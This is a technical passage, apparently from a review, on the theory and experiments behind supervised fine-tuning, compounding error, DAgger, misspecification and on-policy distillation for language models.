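The bound loosens as the model moves away from μ. If training makes a success twice as likely, its ratio is 2, but the formula gives only 1 + log 2, or 1.69. If the success becomes ten times as likely, the ratio is 10, but the formula gives only 3.30. More training on the same data can't tighten the bound.

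Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning also differ in their training steps. A reinforcement learner draws new successes from its current policy, and the weight on its average update grows with its success rate. In the mathematical terms of *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning replaces those successes with examples from the dataset and fixes the weight at 1. Han and colleagues point out that every token in a recorded solution then gets the same credit, including tokens that did not contribute to its success.

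Qin and Springenberg use a choice between two levers to show how the loose bound can lead to a suboptimal policy. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. A policy that picks at random averages 0.75. Its successes contain twice as many right pulls as left pulls, so a clone trained on them pulls right two-thirds of the time and averages 5/6, or about 0.83. Always pulling right would average 1, but the lower bound for that policy is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to the successful left pulls in the data.

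This loss comes from randomness in the rewards. If each response either always passes or always fails, as when a program checks a maths answer against a key, a model that perfectly clones the successful responses never fails on the same prompts. Randomness matters more when the judge is inconsistent, or when an agent works with tools that sometimes break. But real models copy imperfectly and face new prompts, so even a reliable check doesn't guarantee full reward.

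### Giving some successes more weight

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg give the recorded successes different weights. Their method, importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), minimises

− Σ [q(y) / μ(y)] · log π(y)

over the successes. Here q is a delayed copy of the model being trained. A success gets more weight if the model has come to consider it more likely than μ did. When q is close to π, the new bound is close to the true expected reward.

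In the lever example, if we repeatedly train the policy fully and then update the copy, the ratio of right to left pulls goes from 2:1 to 4:1 and then 8:1, and the average reward rises from 0.83 to 0.90 and then 0.94. Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures. This is possible because μ is known. The random policy pulled right half the time, but right pulls make up two-thirds of the successes, so we can infer that the right lever succeeds more often.

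In their language-model experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces written by another model. μ was unknown because they had no access to that model's probabilities. They used the starting Qwen model as a substitute for μ and limited the size of the weights to keep a few examples from dominating. The theory therefore supports this experiment less strongly than the lever example.

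The main comparison was with s1.1, a model that other researchers had produced by ordinary fine-tuning on the same traces. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, iw-SFT scored 66.7% and s1.1 56.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, iw-SFT scored 64.1% and s1.1 60.6%, although s1.1 reached 63.6% when its developers forced it to reason longer. The two models were about equal on MATH500, a broader mathematics test.

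AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the ten-point lead there is a difference of three problems. Qin and Springenberg's model card also reports results on the first AIME paper of 2025, where iw-SFT scored 53.3% and s1.1 scored 60.0%, a difference of one problem out of fifteen. These results don't establish a reliable advantage for iw-SFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also tested iw-SFT with the original limits on the weights, and found that it trained similarly to the paper's own method but ended with lower scores.

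Qin and Springenberg also tried a simpler change on simulated robots, keeping the top 10% of recorded trajectories and including the best of these up to three times. The duplicates restore some of the information about how good each success was. On mixed-quality recordings of a two-legged walker, ordinary fine-tuning scored 58.8, adding the duplicates raised this to 66.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 75.8. On two other mixed-quality locomotion tasks, most of the gain came from the duplicates. With expert recordings, all three methods performed about equally, probably because the recordings differed little in quality.

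### Why reweighted training can become unstable

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) starts from a different way of writing supervised fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. If y* is the recorded response, the gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model) can be written as

∇ log π(y*) = average over y drawn from π of [ 1(y = y*) / π(y) ] · ∇ log π(y).

The term 1(y = y*) equals 1 when the model reproduces the recorded response exactly, and 0 otherwise. It acts as a reward, and dividing it by π(y) gives more weight to recorded responses that are unlikely under the model. If the model gives y* a probability of 0.001, the weight is 1,000. *GFT* (2026) concludes from this that supervised fine-tuning is a degenerate kind of reinforcement learning, with a very sparse reward and high variance.

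The algebra is correct, but the variance arises in a procedure that nobody runs, where the model has to generate y* by chance. Ordinary fine-tuning takes y* from the dataset. The case for removing the weight therefore depends on whether removing it produces better models.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) introduced DFT, which cancels the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. A token with probability 0.9 keeps 90% of its usual update, while a token with probability 0.01 keeps only 1%, so the model learns mostly from tokens it was already fairly likely to produce.

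In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) analyse DFT with the same kind of lower bound as Qin and Springenberg. They prove that DFT's bound is tighter than the ordinary one whenever the model gives different probabilities to different training responses. But DFT also gives more weight to likely responses, which makes them more likely and increases their weight again. Training then concentrates on a shrinking part of the data, the bound loosens and the model drifts from its starting point.

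Their solution, Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), adds a small penalty on KL(base model ‖ model) to DFT. The arguments of the KL divergence are in the same order as in supervised fine-tuning, with the base model replacing the demonstrator. The table gives average accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B on three medical tests and for Qwen2.5-7B on five mathematics tests.

| Method | Medical, 10,000 examples | Medical, 100,000 examples | Maths, 10,000 examples | Maths, 100,000 examples |
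|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4% | 31.4% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Ordinary SFT | 33.4% | 35.7% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0% | 31.9% | 16.8% | 19.2% |
| DFT | 29.2% | 38.1% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| ASFT | 42.0% | 40.0% | 28.8% | 30.5% |

On mathematics, most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning came from the reweighting. With 30,000 examples, DFT scored slightly higher than ASFT, at 27.7% against 27.2%. The penalty mattered most in the small medical run, where DFT, which lacks it, scored below the base model. One possible reason is that medical training data often contains facts the model doesn't yet know, and DFT gives the least weight to the tokens that express them. With 100,000 medical examples, however, DFT did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

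The results also suggest that drift alone isn't the problem. Adding the KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning lowered the medical scores and barely changed the mathematics scores shown here. But Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, found that restraining ordinary fine-tuning helped in another setting. They observe that the term involving the base model is constant in the usual loss, so it doesn't limit how far the model moves. They therefore used a smaller learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. The largest reported gain in win rate on instruction-following tests was from 15.6% to 21.5%. They were preparing models for a later round of DPO, where staying near the base model may be more useful than it is for learning medical facts.

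## How copying errors add up over long outputs

As Pomerleau recognised with ALVINN, a cloned policy's own mistakes can take it into states that its training recordings don't cover, so a low loss on the recordings doesn't guarantee a good result at the end of a long task. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a bound on how much such mistakes can worsen performance, which grows with the square of the horizon (the number of steps in the task).

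### The quadratic bound

Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and that the penalty for each step is at most 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate, the chance that it chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done. It is therefore still in the demonstrator's states, where its error rate is known.
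2. The chance of at least one mistake is no more than the sum of the chances at each of the H steps, which is εH.
3. After a mistake, the learner may be in a state that appears in no recording. Its error rate there is unknown, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of up to H.
4. A chance of at most εH, multiplied by a cost of at most H, gives an expected cost of at most εH².

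Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that for some problems the loss does grow with the square of the number of steps, H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as min{H, εH²}, since a learner can lose at most H over H steps, and attributes the square to the learner's inability to recover from a mistake.

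If a learner has a 0.001 chance of making a mistake at each step (ε = 0.001) and never recovers, its chance of still being on track after t steps is 0.999ᵗ. Adding up its chances of being off track at each step gives the expected number of lost steps. The table compares this learner with one that makes mistakes at the same rate but recovers at the next step.

| Horizon | Chance of at least one mistake | Steps lost if it never recovers | Steps lost if it recovers at once | Bound |
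|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9,001 | 10 | 10,000 |

When a task grows tenfold, from 100 steps to 1,000, the loss grows about 75-fold. Beyond 1,000 steps the growth slows, because the learner already incurs loss on most of the episode.

### Exposure bias

A language model learns to continue recorded text, but in use it has to continue text it has written itself. This mismatch between training and use is known as *exposure bias*.

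Ross and Bagnell's later paper with Gordon cites an example by Kääriäinen from 2006, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If it errs at rate ε when given the correct previous item, then over H items of its own output it can make an expected

H/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴴ⁺¹] / (4ε) + 1/2

mistakes. This is what happens in a chain of yes-or-no values where one slip reverses everything after it, until a second slip happens to reverse it back. With ε at 0.001, the model gets about 5 items wrong out of 100, and about 284 out of 1,000.

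Real text is usually more forgiving, because most words depend on much more than the word before. In the same paper, Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time. It recognised 82% of letters when it treated each one separately. Training it with the correct previous letter as an extra clue raised this to 83.6%, although in use it had to rely on its own guess at that letter. Training it on its own guesses raised accuracy to 85.5%. Exposure bias therefore lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The researchers note that the program's earlier choices affected only a small part of its input, whereas a chatbot's earlier choices make up all of its input after the prompt.

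### DAgger

Ross and colleagues trained on the program's own guesses using DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which needs an expert who can answer questions during training.

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and save the states it reaches, including the ones it reached by mistake.
3. Ask the expert which action to take in each of those states.
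4. Add the answers to the dataset, and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In early rounds, the expert can take control for some steps, because a poor first policy may otherwise spend its time in states that a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Extra laps of expert driving did not improve ordinary behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With the method from the 2010 paper, which gradually hands control from expert to learner, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds, whereas with DAgger it stopped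 falling off after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program with access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get free. Policies trained with DAgger got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states, and later policies learned to escape.

For a chatbot, DAgger would mean asking a writer to continue thousands of half-finished and partly wrong drafts. A stronger model can do this work instead, which is the idea behind on-policy distillation.

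### Recoverability

Whether DAgger removes the quadratic growth of error with output length depends on how much damage one mistake does when an expert takes over immediately afterwards. The *recoverability* constant u measures this damage. It is the largest increase in total cost, across all states and actions, when the agent takes one action before the expert takes over, compared with the expert acting throughout. If u is small, an expert can recover from any single mistake with little added cost.

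This makes the bound linear because it limits the extra cost of each decision handed from the expert to the learner. If the learner controls the first k steps and the expert controls the rest, raising k by one adds at most u times the learner's chance of getting the new decision wrong. Raising k from 0 to H therefore adds at most uεH. If u is 3 and ε is 0.001, the extra cost over a 1,000-step task is at most 3, compared with 1,000 under the quadratic bound.

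In this formula, ε is the error rate in the states that the learner reaches. Behaviour cloning measures the error rate in the demonstrator's states instead, so a cloned policy isn't guaranteed the linear bound just because the task is recoverable. DAgger trains on the learner's states. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, at least one of its policies has a low error rate in those states if some available policy can fit the combined data.

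In some tasks, one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, so u is as large as H and the bound is quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, no method that queries an expert can improve on behaviour cloning. In text, u depends on how people judge the result. A wrong line in a calculation does little harm if the writer can correct it two lines later and only the final answer counts, but it ruins the whole solution if the grader rejects any solution that contains a false statement.

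### A bound without the horizon

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for preferring methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues argue that it makes behaviour cloning look worse than it is. They show that the total error over a trajectory of length H need not depend on H if training uses log loss, the demonstrator is realizable (some policy in the learner's class matches it exactly), and the policy shares its parameters across steps. A language model meets the last condition because it uses the same weights at every position.

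Their result uses the squared Hellinger distance, which compares two policies by the probabilities they give to complete trajectories:

D² = Σ ( √P(trajectory) − √Q(trajectory) )².

Here P belongs to the learner and Q to the demonstrator. The distance is 0 if the two are identical, and 2 if they never produce the same trajectory. After training on n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

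D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π| / δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the learner's class. In words, the distance shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies that the learner has to choose between. With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a 1% chance of failure, D² is at most 0.037. That holds for trajectories of ten steps or ten thousand.

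The older argument measures mistakes one step at a time in the demonstrator's states. It then has to work out what they cost in the learner's states, and this adds a factor of H. Foster and colleagues avoid that step by measuring ρ, the chance that the two policies disagree anywhere in a trajectory. If the demonstrator is deterministic, ρ is the same whichever policy is in control, because the trajectories on which they agree from start to finish are the same in both cases. If R is the largest possible total reward, then

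shortfall in reward ≤ R · ρ ≤ 4R · D² ≤ 8R · log(|Π| / δ) / n.

This is consistent with the earlier table, which held ε at 0.001 as the task grew longer. Two learners with the same average error rate can perform very differently. Suppose one has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at every step, while the other performs perfectly in 999 trajectories out of 1,000 and gets every step wrong in the last. Both have an error rate of 0.001. If neither recovers from a mistake, the first loses an average of 368 steps in a 1,000-step trajectory, and the second loses an average of one.

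Suppose training uses 1,000 demonstrations. The first learner would disagree with them about 1,000 times, spread over most of the recordings, so its loss would be noticeably higher than that of a policy that matched the demonstrator. The second learner's mistakes would all fall in about one recording, so training might miss them, but they would do little harm. The older argument combines the mistakes that are hardest to detect with those that do the most harm, and under these conditions the same learner can't make both.

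### Sparse and dense rewards

The total reward R may still depend on the horizon. Foster and colleagues call a reward *sparse* if its total stays within a fixed range, such as one point for a correct final answer, and *dense* if each step can earn up to one point, so that R equals H. The table gives their bounds on the shortfall for deterministic demonstrators, without constant factors. C is the logarithm of the number of policies in the class, and c is the same quantity for a single step's policy.

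| | Parameters shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | R · C / n | H · R · c / n |
| Dense rewards | H · C / n | H² · c / n |

The quadratic bound applies only when the learner has to learn each step separately and each step has its own reward. In that case, DAgger can help if mistakes are recoverable. When steps share parameters, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the H · C / n bound for every class of policies, even if the learner can consult an expert and recover easily from every mistake. They expect interaction to help in practice for other reasons. In one of their constructed examples, the demonstrator's first action is too complicated to copy but the second is easy, so a learner that can practise gives up on copying the first and learns to correct for the resulting error.

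Real writers vary their choices, and this weakens the guarantee. For demonstrators who vary, the bound becomes, apart from constants,

σ · √( log(|Π| / δ) / n ) + R · log n · log(|Π| / δ) / n,

where σ measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the total reward. If a support team alternates between two equally good styles of letter, σ is zero and the first term disappears. If some of its choices are better than others, the first term dominates, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

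Since σ can't exceed R, the bound still doesn't depend on the horizon H when rewards are sparse. With dense rewards, σ can be as large as H, in which case the number of demonstrations needed for a given shortfall grows with H². Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case, even with an expert on call. The number grows only linearly with H if no single choice changes the expected total reward by more than a fixed amount.

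These formulas are better for showing how errors scale than for predicting them. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent so many policies that log |Π| is about 11 billion. By this crude count, the bound guarantees nothing until there are nearly 90 billion demonstrations. Foster and colleagues derive tighter measures for some simpler classes of policy, but not for large language models.

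If training stops with the loss per demonstration g above its minimum, the bound for a deterministic demonstrator rises by about R · g. H does not appear in this term, but g is summed over all the steps. An excess loss of 0.001 per token over a 1,000-token reply makes g equal to 1, and the bound then no longer rules out losing all the reward. The bound can also depend on the horizon when no policy in the class matches the demonstrator.

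### Tests of the theory

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on tasks whose length they could vary. In each task, the demonstrator was a neural network, and the learner had the same architecture but started from random weights, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy. They scaled the rewards so that longer tasks did not offer more total reward.

Experiments varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps on Walker2d, a simulated stick figure that learns to walk, and Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. The walker's shortfall stayed about the same. In Beamrider, the shortfall fell slightly as the horizon grew, perhaps because each longer recording contains more examples of the same policy. On a simple driving task with obstacles, it rose slightly.

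The language task was to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order, as in "([()]){}". The demonstrator and the learner were both small versions of GPT-2. The shortfall clearly grew with the horizon. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings needing a more complicated policy, which makes log |Π| larger. In support, they show that a measure based on the size of the demonstrator's weights also grew with string length, but grew much less on the driving task.

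That explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the size of a network's weights is only a stand-in for how hard its policy is to learn. The explanation also limits how much the theory can guarantee for chatbots. Long replies are often harder as well as longer, and in that case error depends on length again, because longer replies require a more complex policy.

Continuous actions are another limit of the horizon-free theory. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control problems in which a small error grows by a factor of at least 17/16 at each step until it is large. At that rate, 100 steps would multiply the error by about 430. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) states that changing the learning procedure can't prevent this. It also states that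 the horizon-free theory suits continuous control poorly, because the theory requires the learner to match the expert in a sense that isn't feasible there. These problems are worst cases, since Walker2d also has continuous actions and showed no such growth. Text avoids this particular problem because tokens are discrete.

### Long runs by language-model agents

An agent that uses tools may make hundreds of decisions in one task. Some demonstrations show it how to recover from mistakes. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on command-line sessions recorded from DeepSeek-V3.2, cutting the sessions off at four different lengths. They gave each resulting model eight attempts at every task in a benchmark.

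| Tokens kept per session | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from a failure | Successes without that failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| About 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 |
| About 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 |
| About 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 27 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the later parts of a session teach diagnosis and recovery. Successful recoveries increased, but so did other successes, and the share of successes that were recoveries fell from 78% to 75%. The longer recordings seem to have made the agent better in general. Beyond 12,000 tokens there was little further gain, and successful runs became longer.

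Failures that look like compounding error can also arise when the demonstrator acts on earlier events that the learner can't see, a gap Rohatgi and colleagues noted in robotics. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied why cloned robot policies often do better when they carry out several actions before looking again. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave less room for errors to compound. However, on a simulated furniture-assembly task where the robot saw only the latest two frames, replacing a demonstrator that relied on memory with one that didn't changed the results much more than interventions against compounding error, including a variant of DAgger.

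Language models' private reasoning can leave a similar gap. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a 90-day simulation of a wholesale food business. Each morning, the agent looks up sales records, orders stock and writes notes for later. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B on the 65,235 tool calls from the 44 most profitable runs by leading models on four training businesses. The average log loss per token on held-out recordings fell from 0.499 to 0.273, equivalent to a rise in the typical probability of the recorded token from 61% to 76%.

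The fine-tuned model was run from 24 saved situations on day 60, and its own errors ended 17 of the runs early. In 11 of these, it wrote a tool call with broken formatting, such as a tag it never closed. In four, it broke the rules for using the tools, for example by ending the day in the same message as other commands. In the other two, it exceeded the limit on output length. None of the 24 runs made more profit than the original run from the same starting point.

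An error rate too small to notice in an average loss could produce this result. The model made between 830 and 1,319 calls over 11 to 28 simulated days. If a run lasts 1,000 calls and any serious error ends it, an error rate of 1.2 per thousand calls would end about 70% of runs. Because the simulator allows no recovery from a malformed call, this could happen even if the model never drifted into unfamiliar states.

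Bansal and colleagues offer the missing reasoning as a "plausible explanation". The public recordings contained the leading models' tool calls, but the blocks that had held their private reasoning were empty. The fine-tuned model therefore learned to act without the reasoning that had kept track of the situation between calls. It also learned to make calls frequently, which gave it more chances to write a bad one. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models in the benchmark, averaged 25.6 calls a day, compared with 7.4 for a newer Qwen model.

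The researchers didn't train a second model with the reasoning restored, so the explanation is untested. There is some evidence that the fine-tuning introduced the errors, because the original Qwen3.6 completed all three of its full 90-day runs on another business, although it lost a lot of money.

The failure is compatible with Foster and colleagues' theorem. In the theorem, n is the number of whole trajectories, which here is 44 rather than 65,235. Because the reasoning was missing, the demonstrators may also not have been realizable.

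In the seven runs that reached the end, the fine-tuned model made $1,284 more than the original model did from the same situations, with a margin of error of $1,763. This uncertain figure may also overstate the gain, because it leaves out every situation in which the fine-tuned model failed.

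## When the model cannot match its demonstrator

The horizon-free bound on behaviour cloning assumes that some policy in the learner's class matches the demonstrator exactly. When none does, the problem is *misspecified*, and even unlimited demonstrations leave a gap between the learner and the demonstrator. This can happen with a language model because it is too small, because it never receives information the demonstrator had, or because the demonstrations leave out the demonstrator's reasoning.

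### Three sources of mismatch

Developers often train a small model on the output of a much larger one, and the small model may be unable to represent the large one's policy. Zhang, Gai and colleagues give the example of a maths problem that a strong model solves directly and a weaker model solves by trial and error. The strong model's demonstrations may then consist of steps the weaker model can't carry out reliably, with no examples of the slower method that would work for it.

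A demonstrator may also act on information missing from the recordings. Suppose a doctor diagnoses patients with the help of a blood test, but the recordings contain only their symptoms. Of the patients with one set of symptoms, 70% have an infection and 30% have an allergy, and the doctor is always right. A clone that matches the recordings perfectly writes "infection" 70% of the time and "allergy" 30% of the time, regardless of which condition each patient has. It is therefore right only 58% of the time, whereas always writing "infection" would be right 70% of the time.

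This clone has reached the minimum of its loss. Its policy class isn't misspecified in the narrow sense, because no policy that sees only the symptoms could match the recordings better. The theory limits how far the clone's text can differ from the recorded text, but accuracy here depends on a test result that appears in neither text.

Demonstrations that omit the reasoning are harder to imitate, even when the prompt contains everything needed. If someone multiplies two six-digit numbers on scratch paper and records only the product, the clone has to produce the first digit without any intermediate steps. A model that could learn the full written calculation may be unable to learn to give the product directly. The agent that ran a simulated food business may have had the same difficulty, since it was trained on recordings with empty reasoning blocks.

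### How next-token training can enlarge the gap

If an exact match is impossible, we would at least like training to find the best policy available. Rohatgi and colleagues study how far next-token training can fall short of this. They look for the smallest factor C that guarantees

D²(learned policy) ≤ C · D²(best available policy) + an error that shrinks with more data,

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator, measured over whole replies. For ordinary log loss, they prove that C can grow at least in proportion to the horizon H.

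For example, suppose training can produce only one of two models, and the demonstrator gives one fixed reply to each prompt. The "patchy" model copies the demonstrator perfectly on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives each recorded token a probability of 0.1. The "noisy" model gives every recorded token a probability of 0.99 on all prompts.

| Tokens per reply | Log loss, patchy | Log loss, noisy | Exact copies, patchy | Exact copies, noisy |
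|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 2.30 | 1.01 | 99% | 37% |
| 500 | 11.5 | 5.03 | 99% | 0.7% |

Training selects the noisy model at every length because the patchy model's rare failures incur such a high loss. As replies get longer, the noisy model gets worse, while the patchy model, which is the better one, stays just as good. If the patchy model gave zero probability to even one recorded token, its loss would be infinite, so no finite C would exist and training would reject the model however well it did elsewhere.

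Rohatgi and colleagues offer a partial fix for developers who know the demonstrator's token probabilities, as they may when the demonstrator is another language model. Mixing a tiny share of those probabilities into the student's during training limits the penalty for any one token. This makes C finite, but it still grows roughly in proportion to H.

They also prove that every method that minimises a sum of separate per-token losses will show this growth in some cases, even with unlimited data. However, the proof uses policies that share no parameters between positions, whereas language models do share them, and the best policy available in the proof is already extremely close to the demonstrator. The result rules out a better general guarantee for such methods, but doesn't show how much a typical chatbot loses.

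### What is possible and what is computable

The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the growth. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator compares policies in pairs, scoring each recorded reply between −1 and 1 according to which policy gave the whole reply a higher probability. It then chooses the policy that loses by the smallest margin in its worst comparison. Because the scores are bounded, one disastrous reply can't outweigh many good ones. In the example, it would choose the patchy model at all three lengths. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the method keeps C below a constant, however long the replies are.

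Comparing two models this way is easy, but applying the method to a neural network is impractical because it would require searching over every setting of its weights and, for each setting, every possible rival.

A better algorithm may not remove the obstacle either. Rohatgi and colleagues examined a simplified language model that scores each next token using a weighted sum of fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep C constant for these models, or even limit it to certain very slow rates of growth. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they found an efficient algorithm that reduces C to about H/K for any fixed K, though larger values of K require more computation.

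### On-policy distillation

Another option is to change who writes the training text. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes a reply, and a teacher model calculates the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. Training minimises the *reverse KL divergence*,

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / D(y) ),

where π is the student, D is the teacher and the sum runs over all possible replies. SFT minimises the forward divergence, KL(teacher ‖ student), which averages over the teacher's replies instead.

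The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the student can't match the teacher. In the earlier support-staff example, if the staff sent a muddled mixture of the two styles once in a thousand replies, the reverse KL would be 0.64 for the model committed to one style and 1.46 for the model that spreads over both. On-policy distillation would therefore select the committed model, while SFT would select the one that spreads. Reverse KL heavily penalises replies that the teacher would hardly ever write, but lets the student drop some of the teacher's good ones.

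Han and colleagues write both methods as reinforcement learning, in which each token has a weight that raises or lowers its probability.

| | SFT | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Teacher | Student |
| Weight on each token | 1 | log D(token) − log π(token) |
| What the teacher supplies | Finished replies | Probabilities for the student's tokens |

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.9, the weight is +0.59. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the weight is −1.61, and training makes the token less likely. Like DAgger, the method corrects the student in states that the student itself reaches.

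Han and colleagues point out limits to these corrections. Students quickly approach the teacher's level and then stop improving, and the teacher's probabilities become unreliable when it has to continue from a student's mistake. They also found that most of the weights are negative, which discourages wrong steps without supplying a right one. The weights are mostly negative partly because their average is minus a KL divergence and so can never be positive.

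The choice of problems for distillation therefore matters a great deal. In one of their experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student learned from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The student did best when distillation used only the problems that it had failed in all eight attempts and the teacher had solved in all eight, which were about 2,000 of the 57,000.

### Experts within reach

The traditional explanation is that such methods succeed because they limit compounding error. Zhang and colleagues argue that misspecification matters more for language models. To test this, they needed an expert that the student could certainly represent, so they trained one from the student's starting model using reinforcement learning. Because the expert and student had the same architecture, some setting of the student's weights would reproduce the expert exactly.

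They trained fresh copies of the starting model on the expert's answers, using SFT or on-policy distillation. For comparison, they also ran SFT on demonstrations from a source they believed the model could not match.

| Task | Starting model | Out-of-reach demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The dataset's own solutions |
| GSM8K: school maths problems in words | A small Llama 3.2 model, already fine-tuned on reasoning | Solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scores over 95% |
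| DeepScaleR: 40,000 maths problems, with tests on MATH and AIME | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None |

In Countdown, for instance, the numbers 8, 3, 2 and 1 can make 24 as 8 × 3 × (2 − 1). On all three tasks, SFT on the reachable expert's answers matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster to train. On the two tasks that also had demonstrations the model could not match, SFT on those demonstrations produced a model that performed well below the demonstrator.

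The same gap appeared outside the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested the Countdown models on harder puzzles, with larger numbers than in training. Models that learned from the reachable expert did about as well as the expert, whichever training method was used, while the model trained on the dataset's solutions did much worse. After training on GSM8K, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point when the model had learned from the reachable expert and by more than two points when it had learned from DeepSeek's solutions.

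These results fit Foster and colleagues' theory for realizable experts. Answers in the longest task ran to as many as 8,192 tokens, so errors had room to compound. But the models used no tools, and the experiments can't show how SFT would do over hundreds of decisions in a changing environment.

It is less clear that realizability itself explains the difference between the experts. The reachable expert started as a copy of the student, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discouraged it from moving far, so its answers were probably closer than DeepSeek's to what the student already wrote. An answer can be unfamiliar to a model without being beyond its capacity, and these experiments don't separate the two. Zhang and colleagues also don't compare SFT with on-policy distillation from the same out-of-reach expert, and they rely on earlier studies for the claim that distillation does better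 in that case.

### Why a single step is enough

A student that can't match its teacher's output distribution may still perform nearly as well. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student distilled from it, using 840 answers from each to AIME problems. Based on answer length alone, the models' output distributions differed by at least 30 percentage points in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. A good explanation of what distillation achieves therefore has to consider the reward as well as the distance between the policies.

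Zhang and colleagues treat a whole reply as one step and find a disadvantage of SFT that compounding error can't explain. Suppose each prompt has three possible replies. One is sophisticated and correct, but the student can't produce it. The other two are simple, and only one is correct. The expert gives the sophisticated reply 99% of the time and the correct simple reply 1% of the time.

The student has to choose between the two simple replies, and 99% of the demonstrations don't help. With ten demonstrations for a prompt, the correct simple reply has about a 10% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, the student has to guess, so its overall accuracy is about 55%. With 100 demonstrations, accuracy rises to about 82%.

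If the student could query the teacher for the probability of the student's own replies, it would need only two queries to find out which of the two simple replies the teacher sometimes gives. The teacher assigns one a probability of 0.01 and the other a probability of 0.

The quantity behind this example is *coverage*, meaning how much probability the expert gives to the replies that the best available student would produce. Zhang and colleagues measure the lack of it by

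Cₑ = the largest value of π*(y | x) / πᵉ(y | x),

where π* is the best policy the student can represent and πᵉ is the expert. In the example, Cₑ is 1/0.01, or 100. They prove that for any method that learns only from N recorded replies, there are problems on which the expected shortfall in reward is at least proportional to

Cₑ · log |Π| / N,

up to a fixed ceiling, where |Π| is again the number of policies in the student's class. If the expert is realizable and optimal, the best student can simply be the expert, and Cₑ is 1.

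For learning from the teacher's scores, they prove a guarantee that depends instead on coverage by the starting model. The student's starting model is usually more likely than an outside expert to write replies within the student's reach. But if the starting model almost never writes a good reply, the teacher has nothing useful to score.

The method in that proof is simpler than on-policy distillation because the teacher scores a fixed set of replies from the starting model, rather than new replies drawn as the student improves. So the theoretical advantage comes from having the teacher score replies that the student can write, even if they don't come from the student's latest version.

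### When a good expert is a poor teacher

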